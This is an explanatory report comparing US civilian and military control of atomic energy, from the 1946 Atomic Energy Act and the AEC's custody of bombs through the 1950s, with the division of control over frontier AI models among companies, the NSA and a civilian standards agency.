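# Civilian and military control of atomic energy and of advanced AI

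## What does it mean to split control of a dual-use technology?

On 1 January 1947 the United States Army, which had built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, handed its atomic programme to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body with five members. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the commission owned the plants that made the explosive material, manufactured the bombs and decided which atomic information anyone could publish. Later laws let private companies build nuclear power stations while the government kept the weapons. In 1974 Congress passed a law that closed the commission in January 1975 and divided its work between other agencies.

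The United States faces a related question about AI, but from the opposite starting point. Private companies develop the most capable AI models, mostly for civilian customers, and armed forces and intelligence agencies then adopt or adapt them. No agency owns the technology, and both military and civilian offices have begun to examine it. Proposals to create an atomic energy commission for AI, or to put the Pentagon in charge, would divide control, which has several parts.

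### Dual use

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The term matters most in export law. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, applies it to items that have civil uses as well as military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses (*"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*). The European Union's definition explicitly includes software and technology, and its control list ranges from nuclear materials to computers and information security (EUR-Lex, *Dual use export controls*).

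Calling a technology dual-use does little to settle who should control it. Trucks have both civilian and military uses, and nobody has proposed a special commission to oversee them. Atomic energy was a harder case because the same material and plants served both purposes, and the military purpose was to destroy cities. When Congress rewrote the atomic energy law in 1954, it began by declaring that atomic energy could be used for peaceful as well as military purposes.

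For the question of civilian and military control, the closer counterpart to AI is atomic energy as a whole, including reactors and medical isotopes, rather than nuclear weapons, which have no ordinary civilian use. Much of the published debate nevertheless compares AI to the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that critics object to this comparison because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy.

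Technologies also differ in how much their civilian and military versions have in common. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that the gap is unusually small in modern AI, so armed forces can easily repurpose civilian advances. It lists 26 military systems that use AI or have uncrewed capabilities, from battlefield planning software to drones and a robotic submarine. The list supports the argument better for software than for hardware. A language model that drafts reports for a military headquarters may differ little from one that does so for a bank, but a stealth drone has no civilian equivalent, whatever software it runs.

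### Two meanings of civilian control

Political scientists and historians usually use "civilian control" to mean the authority of elected leaders over the armed forces. *An Essay on Civilian Control of the Military* (Kohn, 1997) gives the standard account, in which officials outside the professional military make or approve every decision about national security, and officers decide only what those officials have delegated to them. Kohn treats civilian control in practice as a matter of degree, judged by the relative influence of civilian officials and military officers. Under US law, the chain of command runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the commander in the field, which places two civilians above every operational commander (NDU Press, 2017).

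The Army ran the wartime bomb project, but it answered to a civilian Secretary of War and to the President, so the project was under civilian control in the broad sense. In 1947 a civilian agency took over the work from the Army. In the history of atomic energy, "civilian control" has the narrower meaning that a civilian agency runs the work instead of the armed forces. This is separate from the elected government's authority over the armed forces, which can be entirely secure even when soldiers run a whole programme.

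"Civilian" in this sense describes the institution, not the purpose of its work. The AEC, for example, was a civilian agency that made atomic bombs.

The two meanings overlap at one point, expertise. Kohn observes that officers can use their expertise and public standing to limit what civilian leaders decide, particularly after a war. A civilian agency with its own scientists gives a president another source of advice. But Kohn also sees a danger in dividing authority, since the military can learn to play one civilian master off against another. He has presidents and legislatures in mind, but the same reasoning could apply to rival agencies.

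### One fuel chain for bombs and power stations

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually breaks into two lighter nuclei and releases energy, along with two or three neutrons that can split further nuclei. The course of this chain reaction depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and runs steadily if *k* is exactly 1. Power station operators keep *k* at 1 with control rods that absorb neutrons. They have time to do so because a small share of the neutrons are released seconds after the fission.

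A bomb needs *k* well above 1. A single neutron becomes *k*ⁿ neutrons after *n* generations. With *k* = 2, the eightieth generation alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, or nearly half a kilogram of uranium. Each generation lasts roughly a hundredth of a millionth of a second, so the whole explosion takes about a millionth of a second.

Fissile material is material that can sustain such a reaction in a bomb. In 1946 Congress used the term "fissionable material" and defined it as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotope 235, and anything else the commission found capable of releasing substantial energy through a chain reaction. Neither plutonium nor enriched uranium comes out of a mine. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting.

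Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 relative to uranium-238. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by their slight difference in weight, typically by spinning uranium gas through long series of centrifuges. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers prefer about 90 per cent. A plant that can enrich uranium for power stations can, with time and some rearrangement, enrich it for weapons, and the additional work required is less than those percentages suggest.

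Plutonium is made in reactors, where uranium-238 absorbs some of the neutrons and turns, over a few days, into plutonium-239. Any reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel therefore makes plutonium, whether or not its owner wants it. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemical treatment can separate it from the used fuel, a step called reprocessing. Operators who want plutonium for weapons take the fuel out early, before other plutonium isotopes build up and make it less suitable.

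A bomb programme and an electricity programme share mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and material can be diverted to a weapon after enrichment or after reprocessing. The 1946 law reflected this overlap by treating electricity as a by-product of making fissile material. If the process released usable energy, the commission could sell it to utilities. Because inspectors can weigh fissile material, the law could also limit its distribution by quantity. The commission could supply it to researchers and hospitals, but never enough for one applicant to build a bomb.

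### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to compute a response to what the user types. Developers set the weights by training. They begin with random values, run the program on passages of text, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words. They then train the model further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks.

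The main physical requirement for training an advanced AI model is computing power. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training text. Llama 3.1, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. Training therefore took 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and Meta used more than 16,000 specialised chips. Some of the proposals that Hatz reviews treat such chips as the counterpart of fissile material. The trained model is much smaller than the hardware used to train it. At two bytes per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

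Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the hardware used to train it. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on a smaller set of examples, to adapt it to a new task or stop it from refusing certain requests. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost.

A developer's control over how its model is used depends partly on whether the weights are closed or open. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests, so it can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and cannot take back the copies. Two of the systems that Simmons-Edler and colleagues list were built from versions of Llama that Meta had released to the public. Scale AI, a US contractor, made Defense Llama, and researchers connected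 with China's People's Liberation Army made ChatBIT.

Three US agencies are involved in the question of who examines such models. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. It is part of the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the present administration also calls the Department of War. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the Commerce Department's civilian agency for measurement science and standards. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

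CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary announced a new name and a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation (Carvao, 2025). By November 2026 its web page was titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for superintelligence. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies had not yet done so.

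### Five separate powers

Civilian and military authorities can divide control of at least five things, each of which has an atomic and an AI version. Several of the AI examples come from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

1. Making and owning the technology. The AEC held title to all fissile material in the United States and owned every plant able to make a bomb's worth in a reasonable time. Private companies train and own the leading American AI models.

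2. Holding the dangerous items. For finished weapons the word is custody, meaning physical possession, and under the 1946 Act the commission had custody until the President directed it to deliver weapons to the armed forces. The dangerous item in AI is a copy of the weights, which sits on the developer's servers or, for an open-weight model, on the computer of anyone who downloaded it.

3. Using them. The President decides whether to order a nuclear attack, whoever has the bombs in store. The developer of a closed model can refuse to serve an army; Meta's licence terms ruled out military use when the Chinese researchers built ChatBIT, and had no practical effect on them.

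4. Knowing about them. Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power, and kept it secret unless the commission released it. In AI the secrecy so far attaches to some of the government's own tests: the order calls for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities, while CAISI leads unclassified evaluations.

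5. Regulating everyone else. Nobody could transfer refined uranium in more than trivial amounts without a licence from the AEC. For AI, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber capabilities, but developers choose whether to submit them, and the order expressly authorises no compulsory licence.

Custody and use are the easiest of these to confuse. The 1946 Act deals with who makes nuclear weapons and when they change hands. As the history site The President and the Bomb points out in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the law does not mention their use, although people often cite it as the legal basis for the President's power to launch them. A civilian agency could therefore have custody of every bomb but no say in whether one was used.

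Congress gave the other four powers to a single commission but kept a role for the military. A military officer had to head the commission's Division of Military Application, and a committee from the War and Navy Departments could take objections to the two departments' secretaries, either of whom could appeal to the President.

For AI, the same powers are scattered, and most are held outside the government, so some proposals would be harder to carry out than others. The President used an executive order to give the NSA its power to designate models, and could use another to move that power to the Commerce Department. Transferring ownership of the models would mean taking them from the companies that built them. Congress hardly faced this problem in 1946, because nearly everything it gave to the commission already belonged to the United States.

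## How did a civilian commission come to control atomic energy in 1946?

Nearly everything Congress gave the commission came from the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Major General Leslie Groves had directed it since 1942, and by the end of the war it had plants, laboratories and offices in thirteen states, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016). Workers enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and made plutonium at Hanford, Washington. Physicists designed the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico. Others had built the first reactor in Chicago, under the cover name "Metallurgical Laboratory".

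The Army ran all this under wartime powers granted by Congress. When Japan surrendered in 1945, the government urgently needed a new law for peacetime. President Harry Truman warned in a message to Congress, published by the Truman Library (1945), that many of the people who kept the plants running were thinking of leaving, largely because they did not know what future policy would be.

### The War Department's bill

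The War Department had a bill ready because its advisers had started early. In July 1944 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, drew up a proposal for domestic control with James Conant, the president of Harvard, and Irvin Stewart. In May 1945 Truman created the Interim Committee, a group of civilians under Secretary of War Henry Stimson, to advise on atomic energy until Congress set up a permanent body. Two War Department lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, then turned the proposal into a bill to create an organisation modelled on the Manhattan Project.

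Royall and Marbury's first draft provided for nine commissioners, five civilians and four from the military. The commissioners would serve indefinitely, and the President would have only limited power to remove them. The two men wanted experts to manage atomic energy with as little political interference as possible.

The Interim Committee carried this idea further when it discussed the draft in July. According to the meeting notes, it preferred to pay commissioners by the day because a salary might expose them to political pressure. An administrator and a deputy would earn about $15,000 and $12,000. These two officials would therefore run the organisation, and the commissioners would come in for meetings.

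In a message to Congress on 3 October 1945, Truman asked for an Atomic Energy Commission that would control every plant, stockpile and activity in the field. He would appoint its members with the Senate's consent, but he did not say whether they should be civilians or military officers. On the same day, Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the War Department's bill, which became known as the May-Johnson bill.

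May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, allowed a single day of hearings, on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant all testified in favour. They argued that the commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse, as the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts. Bush added that competing nations would all want to catch up with the United States.

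### The scientists' movement

Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge objected to the bill and to the way May was hurrying it through. Leo Szilard, Harold Urey and Edward Condon, who had all worked on the wartime project, called the one-day hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. May relented and added a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and the Chicago physicist Herbert Anderson testified that the bill was so strict that it would keep young scientists out of the field.

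The most substantial criticism came in a petition from the Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists, which Szilard gave to the committee. They argued that neither the commission nor the administrator would answer to the President or anyone else for their policies. Outsiders could not correct them either, because the commission's own security rules could hide its decisions. The scientists also observed that the bill required the commission to promote science and the general welfare but provided no way to enforce this.

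Physicists were divided over the bill. Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi found it acceptable, as did J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, though he had some misgivings. Fermi's position is the hardest to explain, because the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also quotes him as saying that the country would lose its scientific lead unless research was free of outside control. Perhaps he thought a flawed law was better than a long delay. In mid-October, the physicist Willy Higinbotham wrote from Los Alamos to the Chicago group that there was "no unanimity of opinion here yet," in a letter quoted by the American Physical Society.

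By the end of October the four main project sites had agreed to send representatives to Washington, where they would meet senators three times a week. In November they formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, with a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters, the Congress of Industrial Organizations and the Farm Bureau supported their campaign. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that a few scientists had talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

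The scientists' campaign worked partly because legislators had no precedent or party line to follow. The scientists also understood the physics, which few legislators did, and the bomb had made them famous. They had an ally inside the government in John Snyder, who ran the office in charge of converting the economy to peacetime. Snyder gave Truman an analysis that faulted the bill for neglecting research into peaceful uses. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November.

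### McMahon's committee and his bill

The May-Johnson bill had gone to the Military Affairs Committee in each house, and its opponents wanted a different committee to handle atomic energy. In September Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, had proposed a joint committee of six senators and six representatives, as *USE OF ATOMIC ENERGY* (1945) in New Zealand's Evening Post reported. His proposal failed, but he held up the May-Johnson bill in the Senate. Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, then persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy and became its chairman.

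With Condon as its adviser, the committee spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics and hearing witnesses. On 20 December McMahon introduced his own bill, S. 1717, which differed from May-Johnson on nearly every point the scientists had raised.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon's first draft, December 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Nine, part-time, with a full-time administrator and deputy | Five, full-time |
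| Serving officers | Could be administrator or deputy | No exemption from the general rule against officers in civil posts |
| Ownership | Commission takes over ores, plants, materials, patents and contracts | Government alone owns and produces fissile material |
| Research | General instruction to promote science, with no means of enforcement | Explicit support for spreading scientific and technical information |
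| Penalties and security | Heavy fines and years in prison for breaches of security | Looser security rules, which Groves considered weak |

Under the May-Johnson bill, a researcher could have gone to prison for sharing results, though histories disagree about the penalties. The National WWII Museum gives a maximum of five years in prison or a $100,000 fine, while other accounts give ten years and $10,000.

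The choice between part-time and full-time commissioners affected who would be in charge in practice. Groves argued that more eminent people would accept a part-time post. The bill's critics feared that the administrator and deputy, who would be there every day, would dominate part-time commissioners. Both could have been right, since even a distinguished commissioner has little control over a manager if he attends only once a month.

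The two sides were much closer on ownership, and Truman moved towards the stricter position. In his October message he had proposed allowing production of the material only under conditions set by the commission, which left room for private producers. In a letter to McMahon dated 1 February 1946, he wrote that the government must be the exclusive owner and producer (Truman Library, 1946). The bill that scientists preferred for its freedom of research therefore also gave the government a monopoly on the material.

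### Was it a contest between soldiers and civilians?

The dispute was only partly one between military and civilian control, though McMahon presented it that way and many histories still do. Both bills would have taken the programme from the Army and given it to a commission appointed by the President. Bush and Conant, who helped originate the War Department's bill, were civilians.

However, there were good reasons to be suspicious of the May-Johnson bill. The War Department wrote it, and officers could have held the two most powerful posts it proposed, administrator and deputy. One clause required the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed. Critics took this as a sign that the administrator would come from the Army and the deputy from the Navy, since two civilians in the same office would hardly need such a rule.

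But most of what the scientists disliked had little to do with whether military officers were in charge. Civilians can also impose excessive secrecy, and a civilian administrator whom nobody could overrule would have been just as unaccountable. In its broader sense, civilian control means the authority of elected leaders over the armed forces. By that standard, the weakness of the Royall-Marbury plan was that the President had little power to remove the nine commissioners, which would have been true even if they had all been civilians.

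McMahon's version was better politics because, although the armed forces had great prestige after winning the war, Americans had long distrusted standing armies. It also suited the Senate, where the special committee's members agreed that the United States should keep the secret of the bomb, although scientists insisted that there was no secret to keep. According to TIME's *THE CONGRESS*, this left the members arguing about whether civilians or the military should guard it.

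Truman adopted the same terms in his February letter. He first recommended a full-time commission "composed exclusively of civilians", and preferred three members to five. He added that former officers could join, and that excluding serving officers followed a principle in American law since 1870. Under a statute of that year, an officer who accepted a civil office lost his Army commission.

### The spy scare and the Vandenberg amendment

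Two weeks later the mood in Congress changed. On 16 February 1946 news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected and exposed a spy ring. Canadian police arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session of his committee, where Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had given Soviet agents details of the bomb project.

The committee then rewrote the bill's section on information and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The section's penalties came to include death for passing atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States. The National WWII Museum credits the scientists with relaxing the limits on sharing knowledge. The President and the Bomb gives a less favourable account, in which late changes defeated some of the scientists' aims. The statute supports the second account,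 since its penalties were far heavier than those that had alarmed the scientists in October.

Groves also wanted the armed forces to have a formal role, which McMahon's draft had removed. He persuaded Vandenberg, the senator who had blocked the War Department's earlier bill, to propose a military board that would work alongside the commission. The board became the Military Liaison Committee, and the provision became known as the Vandenberg amendment. It gave officers a right to know what the commission was doing and to object, but no vote on the commission.

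The special committee finished its bill after more than five months of argument. TIME called it "one of the most sweeping laws in U.S. history" and described the commissioners as "five gods of the atomic mountain". The Senate passed the bill on 1 June by a unanimous voice vote. It met more opposition in the House, where Helen Gahagan Douglas of California defended it against the charge that it would give away the secret of the bomb. She replied that America could lead in weapons only temporarily but could keep its lead in science through free research. The House passed the bill 265 to 79 on 20 July, both chambers agreed on a compromise text on 26 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

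### The commissioners

Under the opening section of the final Act, atomic energy was to serve public welfare, private enterprise and world peace, but always subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". The civilians who took over the programme therefore had a legal duty to put defence first.

The President nominated the five commissioners and chose the chairman, and the Senate had to confirm them. The first commissioners' terms all ended two years after the Act became law, which gave the President and Senate an early chance to replace everyone. After that, terms ran for five years and ended one at a time. Commissioners could not hold another job.

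The President could remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1935 the Supreme Court had ruled that the same words in another statute did not allow a President to dismiss a commissioner over policy disagreements. Congress thus kept some of the independence that Royall and Marbury had wanted, but gave commissioners fixed terms.

The Act does not state that the five commissioners must be civilians, though it does require the President to choose the nine members of a scientific advisory committee "from civilian life". To keep the commissioners civilian, Congress relied on the ban on other employment and on the 1870 rule. The clearest evidence is that Congress set the 1870 rule aside by name for a single post, the military head of the Division of Military Application.

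This officer kept his military rank, and the commission made up the difference between his military pay and the director's salary of $14,000. But he worked for the civilian commission, which appointed him and decided which of its powers his division would exercise. His post was far weaker than the one open to officers under the May-Johnson bill, because he ran only one of four divisions and a civilian general manager, appointed by the President, handled administration.

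### The monopoly

The commission owned fissile material, including any made later. Private owners received compensation, and the commission could let them keep possession of the material but not title to it. Americans needed the commission's permission to possess or transfer the material, and they could not take part in producing it abroad.

Private companies could still operate the government's plants, as they had during the war, but the Act required them to accept frequent inspections and to get the commission's approval before subcontracting any work. Congress also ended patents for inventions useful only in making fissile material or atomic weapons, and paid the holders.

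The commission's monopoly applied even to the War Department, which had built every atomic bomb in existence. The Act made it a crime for any "person" to manufacture or acquire an atomic weapon without the commission's authorisation, and it defined "person" to include "the United States or any agency thereof", apart from the commission itself. The penalty was up to five years in prison, or death if the offender meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it.

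The scientists gained real protection for research in return for this monopoly. In their petition, they had complained that the May-Johnson bill contained no provisions to back up its promises to science. The final Act directed the commission to distribute enough fissile material for widespread independent research. The commission's research contracts could not restrict the publication of results beyond what the law already prohibited. People could also challenge the commission's decisions in court.

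Congress was more cautious about industry. Before the commission could license any commercial use of atomic energy, it had to report on the likely social, political, economic and international effects. The President would send the report to Congress, and the commission then had to wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. Even then, no licence could cover an activity that produced fissile material, except under the Act's narrow provisions for research and for the commission's own plants. Since any reactor running on ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium, this ruled out the most obvious way to build a private nuclear power station.

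### The President, the military and Congress

The President, not the commissioners, decided how many bombs to build. At least once a year, he had to determine how much fissile material the commission would produce. The commission could make weapons only with his "express consent and direction", which he also had to renew every year.

The Act put civilians in charge of making bombs by default, but the President could reverse much of this arrangement by himself. He could order the commission to deliver finished weapons to the armed forces or to let them manufacture their own.

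The Military Liaison Committee had more power than its name suggests. The Secretaries of War and the Navy chose its members and decided their number. The commission had to consult the committee on every matter that the committee considered relevant to military applications, including the development, manufacture and storage of bombs. Because the committee made that judgment, the commissioners could not withhold a subject by calling it civilian. In return, the committee had to keep the commission fully informed about the two departments' own atomic work.

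The committee could object to anything the commission did, planned to do or failed to do if it judged this harmful to either department's responsibilities. Officers could force a final decision by the President only if they first convinced a civilian secretary.

Congress kept a role through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. No party could hold more than five of the nine seats from either chamber. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill mainly about atomic energy had to go to the committee. The committee could compel witnesses to testify, hire its own experts and borrow staff from government departments. This answered part of the scientists' complaint about secrecy, because elected politicians had a legal right to know about the commission's decisions, although most of the public would still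 know little about them.

The Act required the President to transfer the Manhattan Project's property to the commission, including "all atomic weapons and parts thereof". The first commissioners took over on 1 January 1947. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, a lawyer who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government's regional electricity and development agency. Robert Bacher, who had worked at Los Alamos, was the only physicist. Sumner Pike had served on the Securities and Exchange Commission, and William Waymack was a newspaper editor. The fifth, Lewis Strauss, had become a rear admiral in the wartime Navy but was eligible for the civilian commission because he had since left the service.

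## How much control over the bomb did the civilians keep?

The new commissioners had far fewer bombs than President Truman supposed. When they briefed him at the White House on 3 April 1947, they left the number blank in their written report so that Lilienthal could tell him in person. The United States had about 13 unassembled atomic bombs and no team competent to assemble them. The news shocked Truman, according to the *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy).

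Twenty years later the country had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. The AEC had made all of them but no longer had custody of any finished weapon.

### How many bombs to build

The 1946 Act required the President to approve production every year but did not specify how to choose the amount. At first the AEC's capacity determined the amount. Planners projected the stockpile from what the plants could make rather than from the number of bombs a war might require.

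This changed in 1948 and 1949. Tests in the Pacific proved new designs, one of which released nearly twice the energy of the first atomic bomb, and mass production became possible. James Forrestal, who had become the first Secretary of Defense in 1947, decided after the Berlin crisis of 1948 that nuclear weapons were the cheapest way to buy security. In May 1949 the Military Liaison Committee sent the AEC a much larger requirement, based on studies of targets.

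Lilienthal considered the new figures arbitrary. Truman ordered a review, and Lilienthal hoped that the AEC and the State Department would help to judge how many weapons the country needed. The review was in draft when Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The draft recommended a substantial increase. Lilienthal complained that the AEC had seen no evidence to justify this, and feared that Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, would keep other departments out of military planning.

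In September 1952 Truman approved a formal division of the work. The Pentagon stated how many weapons of each type it wanted, the AEC proposed production rates based on what its plants could make, and the President decided on the programme. By the early 1960s this had become a yearly cycle. After the President approved the stockpile, the AEC estimated its output, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, divided the expected weapons among their commanders.

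The AEC could therefore say how many weapons could be built, but not how many were needed. In hearings before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1956 and 1957, General James Gavin put the Army's requirement at 151,000 weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. In 1958 the Joint Chiefs recommended a total stockpile of 51,000 to 73,000 by 1968. The stockpile projected in 1966 was 31,864, so the plants' capacity and the presidents' decisions kept the total well below what the armed forces had asked for.

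### Truman's refusal

The armed forces began asking for custody of the bombs in December 1946, before the AEC had taken over. In May 1948 the Military Liaison Committee said custody would involve keeping account of the weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, lending them for training, and making them available to scientists.

Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued that civilians had to keep maintaining and inspecting the bombs. He said the bombs were so intricate that only highly skilled people could maintain them, and that inspecting them also gave people ideas for improvements. General Kenneth Nichols, who had succeeded Groves as head of the joint military organisation for atomic weapons, replied that troops could not rely on a weapon they had never handled. He also wanted a single chain of command from the President to the combat units.

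Donald Carpenter, a businessman who chaired the liaison committee, saw a possible compromise in which the armed forces would hold the bombs and the AEC's scientists would have access to them. Lilienthal refused. He conceded only that the AEC could not keep custody of weapons at overseas bases. On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin, and Truman sent bombers to Europe, but the atomic bombs stayed in the United States.

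Forrestal made his formal request at the White House on 21 July, in a meeting that lasted fifteen minutes according to Lilienthal's notes (National Security Archive, *Meeting with the President*, 1948). He argued that divided control could cause confusion in a surprise attack, that troops needed to know the weapon, that the armed forces could store bombs where they would be needed, and that military experience would help the designers (Wellerstein, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, 2025).

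Lilienthal repeated the technical objections but based his case on principle. According to Forrestal's diary entry, in the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), Lilienthal argued that the bomb was not simply another weapon, because its use would have the widest diplomatic consequences.

Air Force Secretary Stuart Symington then compared the bomb to goods that a manufacturer improves after hearing customers' complaints. Truman answered that "this isn't a military weapon", because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Army Secretary Kenneth Royall, who had helped write the War Department's bill in 1945, protested that spending 98 per cent of the atomic energy budget on weapons made no sense if the country was not going to use them.

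Truman rejected the request two days later. On 24 July he announced that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities (Truman Library, 1948). In a letter to Forrestal he gave further reasons, including the close connection between custody and research, and the world situation. The decision was perhaps less final than it sounded in public, since Forrestal reported that Truman had told him he might reconsider it after the November elections.

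Custody mattered more because nobody had settled who could order an attack. In May Royall had suggested that the Joint Chiefs might authorise one themselves. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* points out that civilian custody in effect gave the President control over use, because the Joint Chiefs could not use bombs they did not have. In September 1948 a National Security Council paper, NSC-30, stated explicitly that the decision belonged to the President, so his authority no longer depended only on who held the bombs.

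### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test raised the question of whether the AEC should develop a hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than the existing bombs in the custody dispute. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light atoms fuse, and its power has no clear upper limit. In 1949 nobody had a workable design. Lewis Strauss urged his fellow commissioners to begin an intensive effort to develop one, and the AEC consulted its General Advisory Committee, the panel of civilian scientists created by the 1946 Act and chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer.

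The eight members who met at the end of October 1949 all advised against an all-out programme to develop the hydrogen bomb. They gave it a better than even chance of success within five years, but objected that it would compete with plutonium production for space in the reactors and that a bomb of that size would be useful mainly for destroying cities. Six members wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the country should never build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but suggested asking other nations to join in a pledge not to develop it. The committee still recommended producing more fission bombs, including some for the battlefield.

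Three of the five commissioners, including Lilienthal, also opposed the programme. Strauss and Gordon Dean supported it, as did the Joint Chiefs, who thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon if the United States did not. Brien McMahon, who had fought for civilian control in 1945 and now chaired the Joint Committee, lobbied Truman hard for it.

Truman referred the question to three civilians: Lilienthal, Johnson and the Secretary of State, Dean Acheson. They recommended that the AEC find out whether the weapon would work, though Lilienthal had serious doubts. On 31 January 1950 they met Truman for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build one, they said yes, and he told them to go ahead.

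Officers helped defeat the AEC's majority and its scientists, but a civilian president made the decision, with the support of his Secretary of State and the senator most closely associated with the 1946 Act. The opponents' argument also depended on Soviet restraint, but Soviet physicists had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history of the period, describes how the AEC chose sites for huge new plants at Savannah River and Paducah, and how Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller made a workable design possible in 1951. The first full test, in November 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

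### How the armed forces got the bombs

While Lilienthal defended civilian custody in Washington, military technicians were taking over the work at the storage sites because the AEC did not have the staff to do it alone. At one depot, Site Baker, eleven AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who inspected, maintained and guarded the bombs. In March 1951 the commissioners were surprised to learn that the military had been checking the whole stockpile, including the nuclear parts, for some time. The military's role had greatly weakened Bradbury's technical argument, and Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as chairman, called the AEC's custody "an empty concept".

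Truman could give up custody of the early bombs in stages because their fissile material was in a removable capsule, without which a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion. After the Korean War began in 1950, he let the armed forces move bombs without capsules to Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers. The AEC kept the capsules in the United States, ready to be flown to the bombs.

In April 1951 Dean learned that the Joint Chiefs had asked for a small number of complete weapons, and he telephoned the White House. Truman had already decided to agree. He made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief and a nephew of the senator behind the Vandenberg amendment, his personal representative for custody of the weapons. They reached Guam in late June. Hewlett and Duncan call this "a break in civilian custody" in their contents list.

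President Dwight Eisenhower moved more of the stockpile out of civilian custody. In 1953 he approved sending capsules to Guam and to carriers, and in December 1954 he approved storing weapons at bomber bases in the United States and at more bases abroad. The Pentagon's custody history gives the following totals for the end of each fiscal year, in June.

| Year | Weapons | Custody |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | AEC |
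| 1949 | 169 | AEC, with military technicians doing much of the work |
| 1951 | 438 | AEC, apart from a small number on Guam |
| 1953 | 1,161 | Mostly AEC, with more capsules about to go to Guam and carriers |
| 1955 | 2,280 | Divided |
| 1957 | 5,828 | Divided, with the AEC keeping the most powerful weapons |
| 1959 | 12,305 | About 82 per cent with the Pentagon |

The main reason was that the Air Force's bomber command had much less time to go to war. It expected to take 45 days in the late 1940s, and by the early 1960s it had 15 minutes, according to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*. As that time shrank, requiring a civilian to release each bomb went from a minor inconvenience to a serious obstacle.

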